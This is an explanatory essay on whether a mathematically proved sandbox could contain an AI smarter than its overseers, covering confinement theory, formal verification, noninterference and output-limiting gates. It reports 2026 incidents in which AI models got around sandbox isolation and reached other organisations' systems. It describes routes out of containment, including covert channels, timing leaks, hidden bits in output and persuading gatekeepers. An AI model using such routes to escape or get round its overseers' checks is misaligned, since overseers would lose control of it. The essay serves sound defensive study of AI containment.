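# Could a Mathematically Proved Sandbox Contain an AI Smarter Than Its Overseers?

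## What a sandbox is, and what it means to prove one secure

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program inside it can read, change or send out. Web browsers run each page's code in a sandbox so that the page cannot read the files on a visitor's disk, and phones do much the same with apps. AI companies use sandboxes to test their models, especially agents, which write and run their own code. Writers on AI safety often call the sandbox a "box". Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that AI researchers also apply the word "sandbox" to simulators and supervised trials, some of which restrict very little. Only the strict security sense matters for the question of proof.

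A sandbox's containment boundary is all the hardware, software and procedures through which anything passes between the contained system and the outside world. The overseers are the people who operate the sandbox and decide what may leave it, together with the tools they rely on. Much of the boundary is software, and mathematicians can prove properties of software. Some researchers therefore argue that a boundary proved secure would hold even against an AI far more intelligent than its overseers.

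The argument became somewhat more urgent in 2026, when two companies reported that their models had reached other organisations' systems from ordinary sandboxes, which nobody had proved secure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during cybersecurity tests in July, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different sort of failure, in which Claude models reached the real systems of three organisations because a misconfiguration had left an internet connection open.

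An ordinary sandbox is made of programs that people wrote, as the columnist Olson points out in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face*, so it can have bugs like any other software. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Schneier (2026) endorsed a tester's verdict that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) leaves too much open to attack to contain a capable agent. By the end of September, the cryptographer Green (2026) was trying to assess the unresolved debate over whether sandboxes are enough in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*

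### Lampson's confinement problem

The theory is half a century older than the incidents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service might, for example, calculate taxes. The customer can tolerate wrong answers, because they are evidence for a complaint, but a service that secretly passes the data to its owner usually leaves no sign.

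Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program. He accepted that many programs might stop working under confinement, but required that "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data". Because this requirement covers every program anyone could write, however clever, discussions of superintelligence still cite his note about billing and shared files on 1970s computers.

Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as the service writing the data to a file that its owner can open later, or sending the owner a message. Others are less obvious. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the service can hide a few bits of data in the amount. If the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another has it open, the service can open a file to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. The owner's program reads each bit by trying to open the same file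 for writing. The service writes nothing and needs only permission to read. It can also alternate between heavy and light computing, so that another program on the same machine can detect the slowdown. Lampson called paths of this last kind covert channels. They pass information through something that nobody meant for communication, such as the load on a machine or the timing of its replies.

Lampson's rules for preventing these leaks first require that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. If that requirement is met, total isolation is enough to confine the program. This rule forbids the program from calling any other program, where a "call" means any transfer of control that it causes. Lampson thought the rule quite impractical, since even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call and can leak information.

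Lampson therefore relaxed the rule. Under the new one, which he named transitivity, a confined program may call other programs if each of them is either confined too or trusted. The operating system cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if the system blocks every channel it offers. For the bill and the covert channels, Lampson added masking, which means that the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into those channels. For instance, the customer works out the bill, and the service may only accept or refuse the job. The operating system must then keep the program to the pattern the caller set, if necessary by slowing it or by generating needless disk activity to hide the signal. If that takes too much computing power, the customer can settle for a limit on how many bits per second leak out.

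Lampson himself pointed out a gap in the scheme. The operating system has to block every channel, so someone has to list them all, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to do this for even a moderately complex system. He presented his own examples as the full range of what he had been able to think of.

### From leaky programs to AI

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) applied the problem to AI, in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked how to "leakproof" a machine more intelligent than people. Yampolskiy defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it can exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, only if a "confinement authority" has authorised the exchange.

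The wording stays close to Lampson's, but the danger is different. Lampson's customer had valuable data and a suspect program handling it. With an AI, people fear the program itself, and there may be no secret data in the box. The definition also covers traffic in both directions, because what an AI learns about the outside world may help it act there. Even an authorised message is a risk, since it might mislead the person who receives it.

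Covert channels remain, sometimes in unexpected places. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends signals in Morse code by controlling the fan that cools its processor. Yampolskiy, who defined the problem, considers long-term, secure confinement of an AI unlikely and hopes that his own protocol will give researchers more time. His view conflicts with the claim that a proved sandbox would hold indefinitely.

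Lampson's fallback, a limit on the rate of leakage, is also less effective against AI. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, observes that a conventional program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record first. An agent that can reason, and that shares enough background knowledge with the listener, can choose the most harmful fact, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, and leak that, perhaps in a single bit. The limit still restricts how many bits leak, but it no longer limits the damage. The listener does have to know what the bit stands for, which is a real restriction when the listener is a stranger but much less of one when it is another copy of the same model.

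The phrase "smarter than its overseers" also needs a definition, because intelligence has no agreed scale. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) notes that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, was no match for people at anything else. A narrow working definition is enough for containment, under which a system is smarter than its overseers if it can find flaws and plans that they cannot find or recognise. "Find" refers to weaknesses in the boundary that the overseers looked for and missed. "Recognise" is the more demanding condition, since it refers to plans whose purpose the overseers would not understand even with the full record. OpenAI's models went some way towards meeting the first condition in July 2026, when, as Anthropic notes, they used a previously unknown vulnerability. They did not meet the second, because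 investigators could later reconstruct what the models had done.

The usual way to secure a sandbox is to look for holes and fix them, but this is limited by the skill of the people looking. Babcock and colleagues searched a public vulnerability database and found critical flaws from the previous two years in every major sandboxing product they looked at. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to believe that the result would withstand something smarter than a human. They also cite Schneier's Law, the maxim that anyone can invent a security system that they themselves cannot break. A proof would be a different kind of evidence, because it does not depend on somebody having thought of the attack first.

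### Proof and testing

Formal verification means giving a machine-checkable proof that a mathematical model of a system meets a specification for every possible input. The specification states precisely, in a formal logic, what the system must and must not do.

A small example shows how this goes. An array is a row of n cells in memory. Programmers number the cells from 0, so the last one is cell n − 1, and whatever sits just beyond it belongs to something else. A program that reads past the end of an array may pick up data it should never see, and many real security holes have come from exactly this mistake. The following function adds up the numbers in an array called a:

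```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + a[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification is that whenever the function reads cell i, i is at least 0 and less than n. The proof uses the claim that i is between 0 and n, inclusive, every time the computer reaches the line beginning "while". On the first arrival i is 0, so the claim is true. If the claim is true on some arrival and i equals n, the loop stops and the function reads nothing more. If the claim is true and i is less than n, the function reads cell i, which is inside the array, and then adds one to i. That makes i at most n, so the claim is also true on the next arrival, and therefore on every arrival. The function never reads past the end of the array, whatever the array's length or contents. This argument can be checked by a proof checker, a small program that mechanically confirms that each step of a proof follows from the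 rules. The checker needs no information about what the function is for.

Testing, by contrast, can miss a mistake. If the programmer had typed "i <= n" instead of "i < n", the function would read one cell too many. If that cell happened to contain a zero, the total would still be right and the test would pass. More tests would probably expose such a simple mistake, but testers can only try a sample of the possible inputs, since an array of just ten 32-bit numbers can have about 10^96 different contents.

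Tests cover an even smaller share of the possible cases for autonomous systems, because these systems respond to more of their surroundings and can make more decisions. MIRI (2014), a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quoted an assessment of such systems which concluded that testing every state and every range of inputs was becoming impossible. A tester can report at most that, after a given amount of testing, "the system appears to be safe". That may be good enough when failures are random, but an adversary inside the sandbox will look for inputs that nobody tested.

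### Two gaps

The proof about the array is valid, but it establishes fairly little. A function that returned zero without reading anything would satisfy the same specification. The proof also treats i as a mathematical integer, whereas a computer stores i in a fixed number of bits.

In *Verification / Security / Containment*, a set of slides for a workshop on beneficial AI, Kumar (2019) describes a chain with four links: what people want the system to do, the formal specification, a formal model of the implementation, and what the real system does. A machine-checked proof connects the specification to the model. This leaves two gaps that no proof covers, one between what people want and the specification, and the other between the model and what the real system does.

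The specification gap is the difference between what the specification requires and what people want. It can be wide for a sandbox, because "the program opens no network connection" is easy to write in logic and "the program does no harm in the world" is not. Computer scientists can state precisely that a program leaks nothing. One way is noninterference, the property that changing secret inputs never changes what an outside observer sees. But somebody still has to decide which inputs are secret and what the observer can see.

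The modelling gap is the difference between the mathematical model that the proof is about and the machine that runs. Many search programs find the middle of a stretch of an array by adding the first and last positions and halving the sum. In ordinary arithmetic the answer always falls between the two, and a proof that uses such arithmetic will confirm this. With 32-bit numbers, the sum can grow too large for its space and wrap round to a negative value, and the program then tries to read a cell that does not exist. This happens only in arrays of more than a billion cells, so tests would probably miss it too. Yampolskiy's fan is another example of the gap. If the model of the computer has no fan in it, no theorem about the model can rule out signals through the fan, so Lampson's worry about listing every channel becomes a worry about what the model leaves out.

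Engineers can greatly narrow the modelling gap. Kumar describes a program that sorts words, which he and others verified in layers: a specification in logic, functions that implement it, source code, the machine code that a compiler produces from it, and the design of the processor that runs the code. At each step, a proof shows that the lower layer does only what the layer above allows, a relation called refinement. The proof doesn't cover the commercial tools that turn the processor's design into a working chip, the external memory, or the formal requirements themselves, so people have to trust these. If they are in order, Kumar concludes, verifying complex systems is feasible as long as the systems are well specified, though he adds that this is very far from how people normally develop software.

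Anthropic's incidents show how ordinary a modelling gap can be. Everyone assumed, and Claude's instructions stated, that the machine running the tests had no internet connection, but it did have one. A correct proof about the assumed machine would not have made the real one any more secure. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet before a test begins among the precautions that would have revealed the problem sooner. That check compares the real machine with the assumed one, which a proof does not do.

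## The argument that a proof holds however intelligent the system inside is

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling advanced AI, because no system, however intelligent, can "do what is provably impossible". Their plan goes well beyond sandboxes. They want computer hardware that refuses to run any program unless it comes with a proof that it obeys set rules, and they want similar protection for laboratories, drones and chip factories. Applied to a sandbox, their reasoning comes to this:

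Premise 1: A proof about a system covers every possible behaviour of that system.

Premise 2: No intelligence can do what is provably impossible.

Conclusion: If people prove that nothing can cross the containment boundary except in permitted ways, the boundary will hold against any intelligence.

### What the proof covers

Suppose that the only way out of a sandbox is through a gate, a small program that reads whatever the system inside produces. If the output is exactly the word "yes", the gate sends the letter Y to the outside. Otherwise it sends N. The overseers want to prove that nothing except Y or N ever leaves. They can prove this by noting that the gate's code has two branches, one of which sends Y and the other N, and that every output leads to one of them. The proof applies to any string of characters, so it holds whether a chess program or a superintelligence produced the output.

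Premise 1 is therefore true of the mathematical model. The modelling gap remains because a real gate also takes time to reply and draws power, and the model leaves both out.

Premise 2 is also true, but it supports less than it may seem to. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) notes that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot. As far as anyone knows, these limits apply unconditionally. A theorem about a gate shows only that, if the machine behaves as the model describes, nothing but Y or N leaves. An AI cannot make that theorem false, however intelligent it is, but it can look for circumstances in which the machine departs from the model.

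Tegmark blurred this distinction in his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI* when he described the goal as making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics". A proof about software can't establish that by itself. Tegmark and Omohundro know about the difficulty, since their list of unsolved problems includes finding limits on the error that comes from treating a physical device as a computation. So their conclusion holds as long as the machine and its surroundings match the model.

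### Must an unproved system have a hole?

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue the converse, that a system with no safety proof must have a weakness. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his more famous incompleteness theorem), under which any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A statement with no proof must therefore be false in at least one such structure. They reason that because computers have a finite number of states, a computer can violate any safety property that has no proof. A powerful AI may well find a way to do so, and a malicious one would use it.

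This argument depends mostly on the machine being finite. In principle, one could list every state that a finite machine can reach. If the list includes a forbidden state, the machine can violate the property; otherwise, the complete list proves the machine safe. This reasoning hardly depends on Gödel's work. The argument fails for some statements about infinitely many things, such as all the whole numbers, because the structure in which an unprovable statement is false may be an unusual one that nobody intended.

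Listing every state is impractical because a memory of n bits has 2^n possible states. A single megabit, too little to hold most photographs, has 2^1,000,000, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest something like 2^80 as a tractable limit. Practical proofs avoid the list by finding a reason that covers many states at once, as the claim about i did for arrays of every length. The completeness theorem does not guarantee that a short reason exists. Overseers who fail to find a proof have therefore learned little about whether the system is safe, since it may be safe for a reason that would take longer than the age of the universe to write down.

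Even where a violation does exist, it does not follow that an AI could find it. Passwords show why.

### The lucky guess

Tegmark and Omohundro cite computer security as a field where specifications are simple, writing that it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A lock could open for only one password, a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The overseers would pick one at random, with every string equally likely, and keep it from the system inside the sandbox.

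They cannot prove that the system will never open the lock, because the system can output any string, including the password. A violating run therefore always exists, as the completeness argument implies. The lock is still secure by any sensible standard, because a single guess succeeds with a probability of 2^-128. A system that made a trillion guesses a second for ten billion years would have less than one chance in a billion of opening it.

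What the overseers can prove is a limit on the probability. If the system makes at most q guesses, its chance of success is at most q/2^128, whatever strategy it uses. The proof is short:

- Until a guess succeeds, the lock's only reply is "wrong". The system can predict this reply, so it could have written out its whole list of guesses in advance.
- The list contains at most q different strings. The overseers chose the password at random from 2^128, so the chance that it is on the list is at most q/2^128.
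- A system that makes some of its choices at random is picking one such list from many. The limit applies to each list, and so to the average.

Intelligence is no help here. A superintelligence has no better chance than somebody who starts at zero and counts upwards.

The overseers could instead prove, with complete certainty, that the lock opens only when someone enters the right password. But a lucky guesser also enters the right password, so this theorem allows the event they wanted to exclude. "Without valid credentials" could mean without entering the right password or without having been given it, which makes the specification a little harder to write than it looks.

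Some guarantees have to be probabilistic. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this when they call for methods of proving that bad outcomes have probabilities below specified limits, and Tegmark asks for "quantitative safety bounds" in his talk. A probability of 2^-128 is effectively zero. But the proof assumes that the password is random and that the lock reveals nothing except that a guess is wrong, and either assumption can fail.

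Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* explains that good password generators make every character equally likely and very hard to predict, whereas language models do not. If the overseers asked a chatbot for a password, the result might look random, but the limit of q/2^128 would no longer apply. A copy of the same chatbot inside the sandbox might guess the password with much better odds than chance.

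The lock might also compare the password one byte at a time and stop at the first mistake. A guess with the right first byte would then take slightly longer to fail, and a system that could measure the delay could find the bytes one after another. A 128-bit password has 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values, so this would take at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Intelligence is very useful for noticing that the real lock differs from the one in the model, even though it gives no advantage against the modelled lock.

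### The opposite argument, from computability

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, reach the opposite conclusion from Tegmark and Omohundro, and they too appeal to mathematics. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which asks for a program that can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such program. Suppose there were one, called halts. Then anybody could write the following:

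```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop for ever
    else:
        stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own code, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop.

Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that somebody has written a different program, Harm, which can always determine whether running a given program on a given input will harm humans. They take any program T and input I, and construct this:

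```
halt_harm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    harm_humans()
```

The last line of halt_harm is a routine that harms humans. The computer reaches it only if T stops on input I, and running T is itself harmless, so halt_harm harms humans exactly when T stops. Anyone could then find out whether T stops by applying Harm to halt_harm. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

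To get from harm to containment, they call a machine "containable" if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. They also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. It follows that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

They also cite Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. One of their examples is the "password checker problem", the question of whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one input.

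The mathematics is correct, but whether it proves the claim in the title is a separate question. The public heard about the result from the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider uses it to argue that the containment problem is "fundamentally unsolvable" and that people should manage the risk instead.

### Why the result does not rule out a proved box

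The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem concerns a procedure for checking arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, no algorithm can solve the password checker problem, which is to decide for every program whether it accepts exactly one input, but anyone can see that a one-line program that compares its input with a fixed string does. Engineers who want a gate they can prove correct can write one that is equally simple.

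Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change cannot be so restricted. CSER answers that even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs. That may be right, but a sandbox does not depend on it, because only the boundary has to be simple enough to verify, however complicated the AI inside is.

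Suppose halt_harm runs inside a sandbox whose boundary blocks any effect harm_humans() would have on the outside world. Nobody can determine, for every T and I, whether the program will ever reach harm_humans(), but nobody has to, because the boundary will block the harm if it does. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that containment is incomputable itself depends on this kind of containment. They need running T to be harmless, and their reason is that a Turing machine is "isolated from the external world".

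They rule out a perfect filter, one that blocks every harmful action and allows every harmless one. Their argument against total isolation, that it would waste the AI's benefits, is a serious practical objection but not a theorem.

The perfect filter is also unnecessary if a checker may reject every program it cannot prove safe, including many that are in fact safe. Programmers already use tools like this. A commenter on *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* notes that the languages Coq and Idris have checkers that accept a program only if it is certain to halt. Alfonseca and colleagues thought that people would at best have to live with a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This kind of checker errs only by rejecting safe programs. Those rejections make it less useful, and it could be of little use if it rejects nearly everything that people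 want to run.

Melo and colleagues accept the undecidability result but point out that engineers can still build an endless supply of systems with a proved property, by starting from a finite set of proved parts and combining them in ways that preserve it. They also describe a simple way to handle a system that nobody has proved anything about. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy, so every output that emerges meets the judge's criteria. The system must finish its computation, which a limit on the number of steps can ensure. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is harder. They also warn that the guarantee covers single outputs and may not extend to an agent that works in a loop and produces a long series of them.

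Fox has a more technical objection. Rice's theorem applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, and Fox argues that containment also depends on how the program computes it. Two programs can give identical answers even if one of them writes a secret into memory, where someone might read it, and then erases it. So Rice's theorem does not settle whether an algorithm could recognise every contained machine. Fox is right about that, but a universal checker is probably still impossible, because the argument from the halting problem doesn't depend on Rice's theorem. One could replace harm_humans() with a line that leaks a secret and reason in much the same way. Fox also suspects that the problem is undecidable. The example is more useful for showing that a sandbox's specification has to cover memory as well as answers.

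### Newer impossibility results

In 2026, Panigrahy and Sharan proved another theorem of this sort in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. They showed that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted, and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution.

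The proof uses a program G built from the AI system, A. G takes as input a program P and a step-by-step record of A examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with A certifying that P always halts, G runs P on this same input and returns a different answer from P's. Otherwise G stops at once.

Anyone who trusts A can show that G always halts, because G runs P only after A has certified P. But A can never certify G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that certification, and G would have to return an answer different from the one it returns, which is impossible. People who trust A can therefore solve a problem that A cannot. Adding G's halting to A as an assumption produces a new system, which has a new G that it cannot certify.

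Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem limits what a system can correctly claim about programs. It has no bearing on whether a program can get through a gate. It can sound like a result about containment because they extend it to programs that might enter "harmful" states, and because the original version, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), used the word "safety" for never making false claims. An accurate system that answers "don't know" is like the checker that refuses what it cannot prove, and Panigrahy and Sharan have shown that it will sometimes refuse a program that people can see is safe. Overseers who use an AI to verify their software would therefore lose some good programs, though nothing in the theorem suggests that they would accept a bad one. They could also avoid the particular program in the proof by not building a boundary that contains its own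 verifier.

Another of their theorems is relevant to the argument about finite machines. For any time limit, they construct a program and give a short proof that it will not halt within the limit. An accurate and trusted non-random system must still answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost as long as the limit. So a particular checker can fail to solve a finite problem, even one with a short solution.

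Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems while making no mistakes, covering every safe system and finishing in a reasonable time, even if the hardware is finite. A sandbox proof gives up full coverage, since nobody needs a method that works for every possible sandbox. Gumbau Mezquita also notes that a certificate may not stay valid when a system modifies itself. A boundary proof that assumes nothing about the system inside still holds after that system rewrites itself, provided that it cannot rewrite the boundary.

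### Where intelligence matters again

These impossibility results do not refute the argument for a proved boundary, but a more intelligent system would still have an advantage in dealing with unproved assumptions, permitted outputs and people.

Every proof rests on assumptions that people have checked by ordinary means or not at all. In a comment on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects*, a writer who used to work on provable security in cryptography recalls that researchers often prove a design secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or in the formal definition of security. Machine checking should catch most mistakes in proofs, but it cannot detect a wrong definition. People therefore still have to find the holes before an adversary who looks harder does, although they have a much smaller area to search. In the password example, that area includes the random number generator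 and the timing of the lock.

Permitted outputs are a different kind of weakness, because the system can use them without breaking any rule. The gate in the earlier example lets out only Y or N, but twenty replies can form about a million different sequences, and the system inside chooses which one the overseers see. If the overseers use the replies to decide which drug to manufacture, the system is influencing the world even though the boundary works exactly as specified. The proof limits the form of the replies and how much they can convey, but the quality and purpose of the advice depend on the system that gives it.

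People can also open the sandbox. Fox cites five role-playing experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked to a human gatekeeper over chat. He "escaped" in three of them. Five games between humans are weak evidence, but they show that a conversation can be enough to persuade a gatekeeper. Tegmark and Omohundro think that advanced AI will probably be able to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they would rather give the decision to secure hardware that acts only under precisely specified conditions. Somebody must still be able to change those conditions when they turn out to be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest formal rules for this too, such as a defined voting procedure, but an AI that could persuade a gatekeeper might also be able to persuade the voters.

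## What the box must guarantee, stated precisely

The gate that lets out only Y or N can be specified in one line. A sandbox for a useful AI needs a longer specification, which states what the AI may read, what it may change, and how much information its answers may convey. Computer scientists worked out most of the necessary definitions in the 1970s and 1980s, often to protect military secrets.

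### Confidentiality and integrity

*Formal System Verification for Trustworthy Embedded Systems* (Andronick, Klein and Murray, 2012) defines two basic properties for the core of an operating system. Confidentiality means that no program acquires information without authority to read it. Integrity means that no program modifies information without authority to write it. The paper makes integrity precise by requiring that each step a program takes changes only the parts of the machine's state that the program had authority to modify.

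Suppose a box lets an AI read one folder of questions and write to one folder for answers. Integrity requires that nothing the AI does changes any file outside the answers folder. Confidentiality requires that the AI learns nothing from files outside those two folders.

People who work on AI agents also use "integrity" to mean how far a piece of data can be trusted. *SPA* (2026) says that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs, a rule that goes back to the computer scientist Biba. The output of a contained AI is low-integrity data by assumption.

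A program can leak data without breaking any access rule. Lampson's service did so by opening a file it was allowed to read. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, complains that it is easy to build a system that literally complies with an access policy but is obviously insecure.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) avoided this problem by defining security through effects instead of permissions. In Rushby's summary, one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees afterwards. One could test this by deleting the first party's commands from the full list a machine received, then running the machine again from the start on the remaining commands. The second party should see exactly the same outputs.

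For a program that takes a public input l and a secret input h, and produces a public output f(l, h), the condition is:

f(l, h₁) = f(l, h₂) for every l, h₁ and h₂

Any two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. If l is a public input and h is a secret one, a program that publicly outputs l + h fails this test, but one that outputs l + h − h passes because the secret it reads doesn't affect the result.

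The formula compares two runs. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, show that this sets noninterference apart from rules such as "never write to the network after reading a file", which a single run can break in full view of a monitor. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, use rules of the single-run kind for an AI agent, which may, for example, read only files inside its own workspace. Such rules are simpler to enforce, but a monitor that watches one run at a time can miss a leak. Here is a program with access to a customer's bank balance:

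```
quiet = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000000:
    quiet = False
if quiet:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email()
```

Suppose a monitor marks a variable as secret whenever the program changes it inside a branch that depends on secret data, and blocks any email that depends on a secret variable. If the balance is above a million, the program changes `quiet`, and the monitor marks it. The program then skips the next branch, so `rich` stays True and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, the program sets `rich` to False and sends nothing. Anyone watching for the email learns whether the customer is a millionaire. Computer scientists have known about this kind of leak for decades. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found one in CaMeL, a respected defence for AI agents.

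There are far too many pairs of runs to compare one by one. Goguen and Meseguer's "unwinding theorem" solves this by replacing the comparison with three conditions on single steps. In Rushby's version, they concern which states of the machine look alike to the observer:

- If two states look alike, any command from the observer produces the same output in both.
- If two states look alike, any given command leads from them to two states that also look alike.
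- A command from a party that must not interfere leaves the machine looking the same as before.

A run that includes the forbidden party's commands and a run that leaves them out both start in the same state. The conditions ensure that the two runs look the same to the observer after every step.

Building a system by refinement can break noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a specification that permits a system to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without fixing which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the specification seems to leak nothing. But a program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the specification permits, so it is a valid refinement, even though it leaks the secret every time. This problem doesn't arise if the specification determines the output completely.

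### Letting something out

To apply noninterference to a box, one can put the AI's output in the place of the secret and everyone outside in the place of the observer. If a₁ and a₂ are any two outputs of the AI, and l is everything else that affects what people outside see, the condition becomes:

f(l, a₁) = f(l, a₂)

The strictest guarantee would be that the outside world looks the same whatever the AI does. A box that met it would be very safe, but nobody could learn anything from the AI, so there would be no reason to build one.

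Ordinary software has the same difficulty. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives the examples of an election system, which has to publish a tally that depends on secret votes, and a password checker, which reveals something about the password whenever it rejects a guess.

Rushby's answer is "channel control", a policy under which information may flow from one place to another only through a named component. For a box, this means that the AI can affect the world only through the gate. Rushby treats what such a component must itself do as a separate problem. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider observe that traditional policies either forbid all flow or allow any amount through an approved release mechanism. They discuss a middle course, permitting at most k bits per run.

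The simplest way to enforce such a limit is to restrict the gate to a fixed list of answers. If it can send N different answers and nothing else, each reply carries at most log₂ N bits. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice from a list of 1,024 carries at most ten.

This calculation needs no information about the AI, which helps because nobody can yet reliably track information through a language model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), one can only assume that a model's output carries every restriction that applied to its inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests research into measuring how much each output reveals about each input.

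Smith proved that if the box holds a secret whose possible values are all equally likely, and runs a deterministic program with N possible outputs, then seeing the output multiplies an observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try by N. For example, a program that reveals the last five bits of a random 32-bit number has 32 possible outputs, so seeing its output raises the chance from 1 in 2^32 to 1 in 2^27.

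Counting possible outputs is also safer than measuring the average leak. For example, a program might output a random 64-bit secret in full if the secret's last three bits are zero, and output 1 otherwise. It leaks only about 8.2 bits by the usual average measure, but it reveals the whole secret one time in eight. A program that always reveals the last nine bits scores slightly worse on that measure, although an observer has only one chance in 2^55 of guessing the rest. Smith's measure, which counts outputs, gives about 61 bits for the first program and nine for the second, which reflects the danger much better.

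### Repeated questions and the time of the reply

The limit applies to each query, so k queries can carry up to k × log₂ N bits. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe overseers who are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but whose question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They might ask one AI for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half would be safe alone, but nobody has judged the combined message safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if the overseers could check the first half, and settle the first AI's reward, before they asked for the second.

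Garby and colleagues found a practical case in CaMeL. Its security check can block a run, and whether it does may depend on a secret, which leaks one bit. Most systems that track information tolerate a leak that small. But CaMeL's checks ran inside an ordinary retry loop, so an attacker could repeat the run and extract the whole secret one bit at a time. A specification therefore has to limit the total leaked over the life of the box, or at least the number of queries.

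The AI can also convey information through the timing of its reply. If a yes-or-no answer can arrive at any millisecond within ten minutes, there are 1.2 million distinguishable replies, which carry about 20 bits instead of one. The overseers can prevent this by having the gate release every reply at a fixed time, though timing signals inside the hardware are harder to remove.

### Long answers with one bit of choice

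A limit of one bit applies to the AI's choice of answers, not to their length. An answer can be long even if the AI has almost no choice about it, so the limit doesn't necessarily exclude almost every useful answer.

Suppose the overseers want to know the two primes, p and q, whose product is a large number n. Finding them can be extremely hard, but the gate can easily check an answer by confirming that p is greater than 1, that p is no larger than q, and that p × q = n. Because a number has only one factorisation into primes, exactly one pair passes. The AI can therefore either supply that pair or decline, which is at most one bit of choice, even if the primes are hundreds of digits long.

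If the gate accepted the primes in either order, there would be three possible replies, or about 1.6 bits. If it forwarded the AI's text instead of reading the numbers and printing them again, the AI could hide a message in extra spaces or leading zeros. The gate must also give the same response to every wrong answer, because two different error messages would give the AI another choice.

Free text can carry far more information. A page of 3,000 characters, drawn from the 95 that a standard keyboard can type, can hold nearly 20,000 bits. English prose is much more predictable than random characters, but even at one bit per character the page would carry 3,000 bits.

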